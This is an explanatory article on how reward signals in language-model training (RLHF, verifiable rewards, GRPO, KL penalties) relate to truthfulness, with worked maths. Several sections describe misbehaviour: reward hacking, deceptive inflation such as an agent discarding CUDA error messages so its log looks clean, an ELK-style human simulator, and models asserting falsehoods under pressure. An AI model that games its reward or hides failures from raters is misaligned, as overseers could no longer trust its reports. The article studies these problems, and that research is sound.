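# What reward signals can and cannot teach language models about truth

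## How rewards are used to train language models

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers train the model in two broad stages. During pretraining, they adjust it on a very large amount of text until it predicts well how passages continue. During post-training, they have it answer questions, give each answer a numerical score called the reward, and adjust the model again so that answers with high rewards become more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they try.

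The reward may come from people who compare answers, from a program that checks an answer against a key, or from a measure of how well an answer agrees with sources or with the model's other answers. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) put the main methods into one formal framework and conclude that they differ much more in what the reward means than in the algorithm that maximises it. Whether training makes a model more truthful therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

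### Why likely text and true text differ

The pretraining objective has no term for truth. A model lowers its prediction error by giving high probability to whatever people tend to write next, including superstitions, jokes and out-of-date figures. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and tested the models of the day on them. The questions cover health, law, finance and other subjects.

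They separate two sources of error. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered 14812; the product is 152,643. Here the model had not learned multiplication well enough, and a larger model should do better. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood: a false answer that is likely in the training text, so that better learning of the text makes it more likely too. (Even text free of falsehoods would leave a text predictor with some errors, for statistical reasons.)

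The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The benchmark counts "No comment" as truthful; if an answer must also be informative, the figures fall to 21% and 87%. Also, 437 of the questions remained after filtering out those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so some may exploit weaknesses unrelated to imitation. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that the trend with size has since reversed, with still larger models scoring higher. The argument behind the original result still holds, though, because predicting text rewards a popular error exactly as much as an equally popular truth.

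### Rewards from human judgement

Suppose the policy is asked what the poverty rate in the United States was in 2020, and it produces two replies. Reply a is just the correct answer, "11.4%". Reply b is a fluent paragraph that puts the rate at 13.2% and explains how the pandemic raised it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person chooses between a model's answers. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For each prompt, they then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the developers put helpfulness first during training, and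 told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

People are too slow to score every answer that training generates, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r and turns two scores into a probability by the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

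Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the sigmoid formula by giving each answer a hidden strength p, so that a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this probability into sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the answer's score. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded choices. If 73 of 100 raters prefer a fluent paragraph about the poverty rate to the bare figure, the best fit scores the paragraph about 1 point higher, since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73.

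The reward model predicts which of two replies raters will prefer using only the difference between their scores. Adding five to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so no particular score corresponds to a reply being true. When both replies are false, one still gets a higher score unless raters split evenly.

The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. In its basic form, training seeks to maximise the average, over questions x and the policy's answers y, of

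r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the policy and π_ref is the model from which this stage of training started. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and the second term as a whole is the KL penalty. If training triples the probability of an answer, the logarithm is about 1.1, and with β at 0.04 that answer loses 0.044 of its reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, the tendency of a policy to drift towards answers that the reward model scores highly for bad reasons. It anchors the policy to a model that learned by imitating text. A superstition that was probable at the start costs nothing to keep.

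Human judgement still taught models something about truth. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the set of questions that includes the one about the mirror, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In tasks where the answer should stay within a supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check those answers against the text on the screen, which they cannot do for a fact from outside the text, such as a poverty rate.

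### Rewards from an automatic check

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps RLHF's training objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, sets of rules and executable tests as possible verifiers. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective in its usual form, with a reward of 0 or 1 and the same KL penalty as RLHF.

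For the poverty question, the developer stores 11.4 in an answer key and tells the model to put its final figure in a box. A program then compares the boxed figure with the key. The bare figure now scores 1, and the fluent paragraph scores 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this method for mathematics. For programming, it describes using a compiler to run the model's code against prepared test cases.

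*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a now widely used method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. The policy answers each question many times. Each answer's advantage, the quantity that drives the update, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Earlier practice required a separate network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline that the group's average provides. DeepSeek-R1's developers sampled 16 answers per question. If four of the 16 are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the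 others, with a cap on how much any single update can gain from changing these probabilities.

When all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average and the group provides no training signal; *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. Training against an answer key can therefore only reinforce facts that the policy already produces sometimes. The reward also applies to the whole answer, so every token in a successful reply receives the same advantage. A false sentence that appears beside the right figure becomes more probable too, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. A reply of "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong figure.

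Developers treat the KL penalty as optional here. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1's developers set it to 0.001, while *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) leave the penalty out to encourage exploration. Leaving it out is easier to justify with an answer key than with a reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Automatic checks also make errors.

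One model can be trained with both kinds of reward. DeepSeek-R1 learned mathematics, coding and logic from rule-based checks, and general conversation from reward models. To train the reward model for helpfulness, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of responses, judging each pair four times. Either kind of reward could score a question about the poverty rate, but a question about the causes of poverty goes to the reward model because a rule has no single figure to check.

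### Truth, factuality, consistency, calibration and honesty

Researchers use these words loosely, and a reward may improve one of the properties without changing the others. The poverty question can illustrate all of them.

A claim is true if it describes the world as it is. Factuality is agreement with the world as a test measures it, which in practice means agreement with an answer key or retrieved sources. If the correct answer were 11.4% but someone had mistyped it in the key as 14.1%, the reply "11.4%" would be true but fail the test. Errors in answer keys are a practical concern. When Lin and colleagues asked an outsider to check 100 of their questions, the outsider disagreed with 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the mistakes were the outsider's. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also distinguishes factuality from truth within a supplied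 context, such as a word problem about an imaginary country whose poverty rate is 30%.

A model is consistent if its answers don't contradict each other. For example, telling one user that 11.4% of Americans were poor and another that fewer than one in twenty were would be inconsistent. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as they would be if the model answered 14% every time.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which can only be judged over many answers. If it gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence, about seventy should be correct. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is correspondingly low. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) names expected calibration error as the usual measure, which summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy.

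*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A model that answers 11.4% when asked plainly, then writes "below 5%" in a press statement to please a client, is dishonest, however well it scores on factual questions. Ren and colleagues measure honesty by asking a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, treating a stable answer as its belief, and comparing that with what it asserts under pressure. No model in their results gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. Accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Similarly, in *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14).

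Researchers differ on how to separate honesty from truthfulness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) includes factual accuracy in its definition of honesty. Ouyang and colleagues decided that they could not infer a model's beliefs and measured truthfulness instead. The distinction matters for training because grading with an answer key compares a statement only with the recorded fact, so an honest mistake and a deliberate falsehood both score 0.

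### Grounded rewards

*Truthful AI* suggests a way to recognise a lie without looking inside the speaker, which is to consider what the speaker would say in similar situations where the facts were different. A false statement is a lie if, across those situations, what the speaker says depends closely on what benefits them and hardly at all on the facts. A similar test works for rewards: a reward is grounded if its value would change when the fact in question changed. For example, a reward for answering "11.4%" to a question about the 2020 poverty rate is grounded if the same model would lose the reward for the same answer had the rate been 13.2%.

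A rater's vote reflects whether an answer is true only to the extent that the rater knows the facts or checks them. If the official statistics were different, a rater who looked them up would vote differently, but one who judged by fluency and detail would not.

An answer key passes the test if its compiler copied the figure from the statistics, because a different statistic would have produced a different key. The key fails for any entry that is misprinted or out of date.

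A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the output. Suppose a model has to write a function that computes a poverty rate from a table of household incomes. The test runs the function on a small table whose poverty rate is known, so the test result depends on how the function handles that table. The result is well grounded in the code's behaviour on the inputs tried, but it doesn't show how the code behaves on others. A test that only checks whether the function returns 11.4 works the same way as an answer key.

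A reward based on a majority vote among the model's own answers uses no information from outside the model. If developers sample 16 answers about the poverty rate and reward those that match the most common figure, a change in the actual rate would not affect the vote. The vote can still be evidence of the right answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only by automatic checks, solved 77.9% of the problems in a mathematics competition with single answers and 86.7% when its developers took the majority of its answers. Voting helped because the model had already learned much that was correct. But if a model usually answers that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the majority vote would select that superstition.

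### Reward hacking

A grounded reward can still teach the wrong behavior if it is grounded in the wrong fact. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

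The points here were the proxy reward, the score used in training. The true reward was finishing the race quickly, which the researchers had assumed the score would reflect. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it. More training would not have helped because, as Google DeepMind (2020) explains, the points for targets had made circling the optimal policy.

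One remedy OpenAI proposed at the time was human feedback, and a very small amount might have been enough to stop the boat from circling. That is plausible because anyone watching can see that the boat is on fire. RLHF applies the same remedy to language, but a wrong poverty rate in a well-written paragraph looks much like a right one, and the rater's approval is itself the score that training tries to raise. RLVR replaces the rater's judgment with a program's check, but only for questions whose answers a program can check. The question is whether any of these signals, alone or together, can supply the factual and consistency constraints that text prediction lacks.

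## Theory: when a reward can tell a true answer from a false one

A reward changes how often a model gives the true answer instead of a false one only if the two answers get different scores. The RLHF objective determines how much a given difference matters and what happens when raters tend to prefer the false one.

### How a reward moves the odds

Take a single question and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y. Training seeks the highest average of r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The best possible policy is

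π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula into r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z and put the right-hand side in place of the reward. The objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

where KL(π, π*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from π*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so nothing does better than π*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the same exponential form in their proofs about faulty rewards.

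When we compare two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Training multiplies the policy's starting odds of giving one answer rather than another by a factor that depends only on the gap between their rewards. Suppose raters cannot tell the right poverty rate from a wrong one and choose each half the time. The reward model then learns to score both equally, so the factor is 1 and training teaches the policy nothing about which figure is true. A policy that was three times as likely to give the right figure stays three times as likely to give it. Likewise, if raters cannot tell a superstition from the truth, a policy that started out favouring the superstition by nine to one still does.

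The false answer can nevertheless become more common. Suppose the policy initially gives the right figure 30% of the time, the wrong one 10%, and "I don't know" 60%, and raters score both figures one point above "I don't know". With β at 0.5, the shares become about 62%, 21% and 17%. The right figure is still three times as common as the wrong one, but the policy now states the wrong one about twice as often as before.

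Raters who mostly prefer the false answer do more damage. If 70% of them choose it, the reward model learns to score it higher than the true answer by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(ln(7/3) / 0.5) = (7/3)², or about 5.4. If the policy started with odds of 3 to 1 for the true answer, they fall to about 0.55 to 1. Counting only these two answers, the policy goes from being right 75% of the time to about 36%. If 70% of raters had preferred the true answer instead, its odds would have risen to about 16 to 1.

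In general, a share p of raters multiplies the odds by (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β, so a small β turns a modest majority into near certainty. With DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, the 70% majority would multiply the odds by about 1.6 billion. Training runs move toward that optimum but stop long before they reach it.

If a share k of raters look up the figure and choose correctly, while the rest prefer the false answer 70% of the time, the true answer gets k + 0.3(1 − k) of the votes. This is a majority when k is above 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, more training makes the policy less truthful. Researchers have to measure how strongly raters lean towards false answers, and on which questions.

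In the formula, the policy can change its answer to one question without affecting its answers to others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so rewards on questions that raters can judge may change its behaviour on questions they cannot. This could help if the policy learns to be accurate in general, or hurt if it learns to sound accurate, and the mathematics of the optimum does not determine which will happen.

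### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reads a paragraph about poverty without checking the statistics sees the same words whether the figure is right or wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in this situation. It starts with a rater who sees everything and chooses between outcomes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, this rater's choices determine the value of every outcome up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

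They then let the rater see only an observation, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what produced it and chooses based on the expected value. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks to the rater.

For any policy, Lang and colleagues measure the average amount by which raters overestimate its results and the average amount by which they underestimate them. By definition,

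apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the policy that looks best differs from the one that is really best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The paper's theorem shows that raters must then overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The paper calls the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy raises its apparent value while raters become more mistaken in its favour. It calls the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to correct an unfairly low impression. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and it concerns the optimum with unlimited data.

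In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA, and it can discard the error messages if the CUDA installation fails. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried to install it. When the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent gets more reward by discarding errors than by leaving them in the log. In a second example, a successful installation of the package NumPy leaves no message by default. A suspicious rater takes the missing message to mean that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. A language model makes similar choices about whether to mention that a source was out of date and how much supporting detail to give a sceptical reader.

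The obvious remedy is to model what the rater could see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected method found it in three, though by their own analysis one of those successes was luck. The corrected method failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the rater's choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. Even infinitely many comparisons and a perfect model of the rater would leave the two values undetermined. This is the case in the odds formula where two answers look identical and so must share a score.

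The one exception, which Lang and colleagues regard as unrealistic, is when raters know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about it. Their estimates would then be right on average even if they observed nothing. They would know how often the policy invents figures and discount its claims accordingly.

### Accurate raters are not always enough

The problems so far have come from raters' mistakes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe a problem that remains even when every label in the training data is correct. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond.

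An AI system runs the building. One part of it, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that look good. Some plans may be too complicated for them to follow, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a picture in front of the camera would look excellent. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the information inside the predictor to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

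The natural method is to train the reporter on easy cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that.

On the easy cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so they get the same score and the training data doesn't favor either. When the tampering is undetectable, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If raters make occasional mistakes in the training data, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

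Almost the same problem arises in RLHF. Suppose one policy gives the answer its own knowledge supports, and another gives the answer a rater would believe is correct. Both earn the same reward when the rater is right, but the second earns more when the rater is wrong. Better raters are wrong less often, but the first policy still never earns more than the second.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to build better training data and find a possible failure for each. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred, gets it right. That second reporter would still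 miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

Their next proposal is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that the labels cover such attacks too. This fails if training a predictor takes less computing power to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling scientific explanation. The predictor would then use facts that nobody with the same computing power could explain to the person writing the labels.

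The last of the three uses machine learning to search for the change in human beliefs that would let people predict the videos best. Even if that search works, the resulting beliefs might include nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Someone who adopted them could then predict the camera image perfectly but have no way to answer the original question.

Since better data alone doesn't guarantee the honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues turn to methods that favour it even when both reporters fit the data equally well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one suggestion, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a human simulator looking at an unchanging video would always give the same answer. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the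 situations a human would consider possible. Its answers vary, but they aren't informative.

These are all worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent scenario in which it fails, however improbable. They still think it plausible that simple training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already computes what is happening in the scene. But they show that a model can score perfectly on questions people can answer and still give systematically false answers to the rest.

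### Tasks that no reward expresses

Some kinds of truthful behaviour may be impossible to express as a reward at all. Theorists have studied this question mainly for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on the history that led there, and which add up over the steps of a task.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent can take. For each meaning, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses. If the state records only the robot's position, the reward for going north from a square cannot depend on whether the robot was already going north.

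A smaller case shows the reason. Suppose an agent passes through two states, picks action 1 or action 2 in each, and should use each action exactly once. The acceptable sequences are 12 and 21. Because rewards add up, the totals for 12 and 21 together contain the same four numbers as the totals for 11 and 22 together. If both acceptable sequences earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must earn it too. (For the same reason, scores that judge a model's answers one at a time cannot penalise a contradiction between them.)

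Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or determines that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment and the task.

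Whether Markov rewards are limited depends partly on how a task is defined. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that if a task is just one desired policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They prefer a stricter definition, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. Under this definition, they prove limits for three families of tasks. A Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It cannot express most attitudes to risk, such as preferring a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. It also cannot capture, across different environments, a requirement about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

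These theorems constrain language models less than they may seem to. In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so it includes the history. Kwa and colleagues model RLHF this way, with each action appending a token and the reward depending on the finished text. A developer who scores the finished string can give 1 to "12" and "21" and 0 to "11" and "22", which removes the obstacle. The limit on risk disappears as well, because each text can be reached by only one sequence of tokens. Skalse and Abate note that in environments with this branching structure, a reward can follow any transformation of another reward's total. They give this exception little weight because exploiting it takes detailed knowledge of the environment. A developer already has that knowledge for plain text, where appending a token always has the same result, but would have to acquire it for a model that operates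 software or searches the web.

The limit on combining objectives still applies, because it concerns averages over many responses. Suppose a developer wants truth to come first, with helpfulness only breaking ties. Giving 100 points for a true answer and between 0 and 1 for helpfulness achieves this for any single pair of answers. But training maximises the average reward, so a policy that makes one more error per thousand answers loses only 0.1 points and still scores higher overall if its average helpfulness is 0.2 points higher. Another rule a developer might want is "be as helpful as possible while giving false answers to at most 5% of questions". Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward ranks policies as either rule would. They add that other training algorithms can handle such rules, for example by keeping the objectives separate instead of combining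 them into one number.

A reward for honesty needs evidence of what the model believes, such as its other answers or its internal state. Without it, a reward computed only from the question and the text gives "11.4%" the same score whether or not the model's own knowledge supports that figure.

### Rewards that nobody can compute

For factual truth, by contrast, a suitable reward always exists. A reward of 1 for a response whose claims are all true and 0 for any other ranks responses the way we want for every question with a definite answer. No theorem about Markov rewards rules this out. For the 2020 poverty rate, the developer can compute this reward because a statistical agency has already calculated the rate. The question about the diamond has an equally simple reward, 1 for the correct yes or no, but no one can calculate it in the difficult cases.

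Most questions people ask a language model fall somewhere in between. A developer can check a date in a biography with some effort, but can only partly check a claim about why poverty fell. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. In each case the developer lacks information about the world, which a more expressive form of reward would not provide. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues constructs a reward quickly once someone has specified which policies are acceptable, but for a hard factual question that specification would already contain the answer.

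### When a higher score can mean a worse policy

Developers usually can't compute the true reward, so they train on a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the average proxy reward can never reduce the average true reward.

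The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 point, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A small change in the rooms' true values can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

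Language models give different answers with different probabilities, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose that, for the poverty question, the exact figure has a true value of 1, a vague range that contains it 0.5, and a wrong figure 0. Raters score them 1, 0.9 and 0, which is the right order. Now compare a policy that always gives the vague range with one that gives the exact figure 70% of the time and the wrong figure 30% of the time. The first has a higher average rater score (0.9 against 0.7) but a lower average true value (0.5 against 0.7). The raters' scores are therefore a hackable proxy even though they rank every answer correctly, because they don't reflect how much better one answer is than another.

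Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Among all policies that choose at random among their actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. The same is true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. Their proof covers Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it.

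How much this matters depends on whether training would encounter the two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders. In the poverty example, the exact figure scores best on both rewards, so training that reaches the optimum gives the right answer, and the damage occurs only before that point. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They describe their definition as arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Even so, they recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before deployment.

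Later work has looked for a more usable condition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original condition too restrictive and argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to only two policies, the starting policy and the optimal policy for the paper's proxy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable for that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it is probably closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether training made the model worse.

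### Large errors and errors that depend on the answer

The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues examine when it succeeds. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error, and find that this depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

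Suppose the chance that a response from the starting policy scores above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Suppose training then moves probability onto these responses until they make up 10/t of the output. Since each scores more than t, they add at least about 10 to the average reward. With t at 1,000, they make up 1% of the output, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t at a million, they make up one response in 100,000, and the divergence is only about 0.0003, but the gain in reward is as large as before. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 however large t was.

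When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies are on average no better than the starting one, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The result needs no assumption about how error and true value are related. It shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would usually produce one.

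Their positive result requires more assumptions. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without bound as β shrinks. The value of a factual answer does have an upper limit, but the odds formula gives a similar result. If true answers are worth 1, false ones are worth 0, and errors are distributed the same way among both, then the errors cancel and training multiplies the odds of a true answer by exp(1/β). With β at 0.25, odds of 3 to 1 become about 160 to 1.

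Errors that average zero aren't enough here; they must also be independent of whether the answer is true. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution around zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 among true answers and 1 among false ones. This might happen because a writer who ignores the facts has more freedom to make an answer attractive or absurd. The odds of truth then change by a factor of exp(1/β − 0.375/β²). At β = 0.75 the factor is about 1.9, so odds of 3 to 1 improve to nearly 6 to 1. At β = 0.375 the odds stay at 3 to 1. At β = 0.25 they fall to about 0.4 to 1, even though the reward is still right on average, because strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, and those are false answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues construct a similar case, and they suspect that this kind of dependence explains earlier experiments in which a policy's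 quality first rose and then fell as training on a reward model continued.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores roughly followed a normal distribution, both for 30,000 random token strings scored by the smaller model and for 16,000 texts written by a chat model and scored by the larger one. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found little to exploit. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have gained about 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. They measured the total score and infer from it that the error is probably light-tailed too. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

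A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range, as RLVR does with rewards of 0 or 1. A rare response then can't offset its low probability with an enormous score. But a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same reward of 1 as the right answer, and their relative odds stay the same as after pretraining.

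## Theory: how scoring affects guessing and stated confidence

A model asked for a fact it doesn't know can guess, decline to answer, or answer and state how confident it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that current scoring favours guessing. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. They argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even from error-free text, and that the way developers grade models afterwards does little to discourage them.

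### Why true text still produces false statements

The argument about pretraining compares writing valid text with recognising it. The set of plausible texts is finite and consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E. All training text comes from V. The error rate, err, is the probability that the pretrained model writes something in E.

Now imagine a test that asks of each text whether it is valid. Half the items are valid texts, appearing as often as they do in real text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong (iiv stands for "is it valid"), then

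err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often they occur in real text.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

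The other mistake is to reject valid text. Suppose a share b of real text falls below the threshold. Rejecting it adds b/2 to the test error. The model's own output must also fall below the threshold with probability b, give or take δ. At most |V| valid texts fall below the threshold, and the model produces each with probability at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of its output. The rest of the output below the threshold is false, and its probability is at least b − δ − |V|/|E|.

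A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. A model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. If the model has to name a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.73%.

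The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining reduces δ. Suppose 70% of real text lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's output does. Multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would improve the model's predictions. δ equals the rate at which the prediction error changes as this factor moves away from 1, so a model that has finished learning such simple adjustments has a δ near zero. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probabilities with which the model produces text, not any confidence the model states in words.

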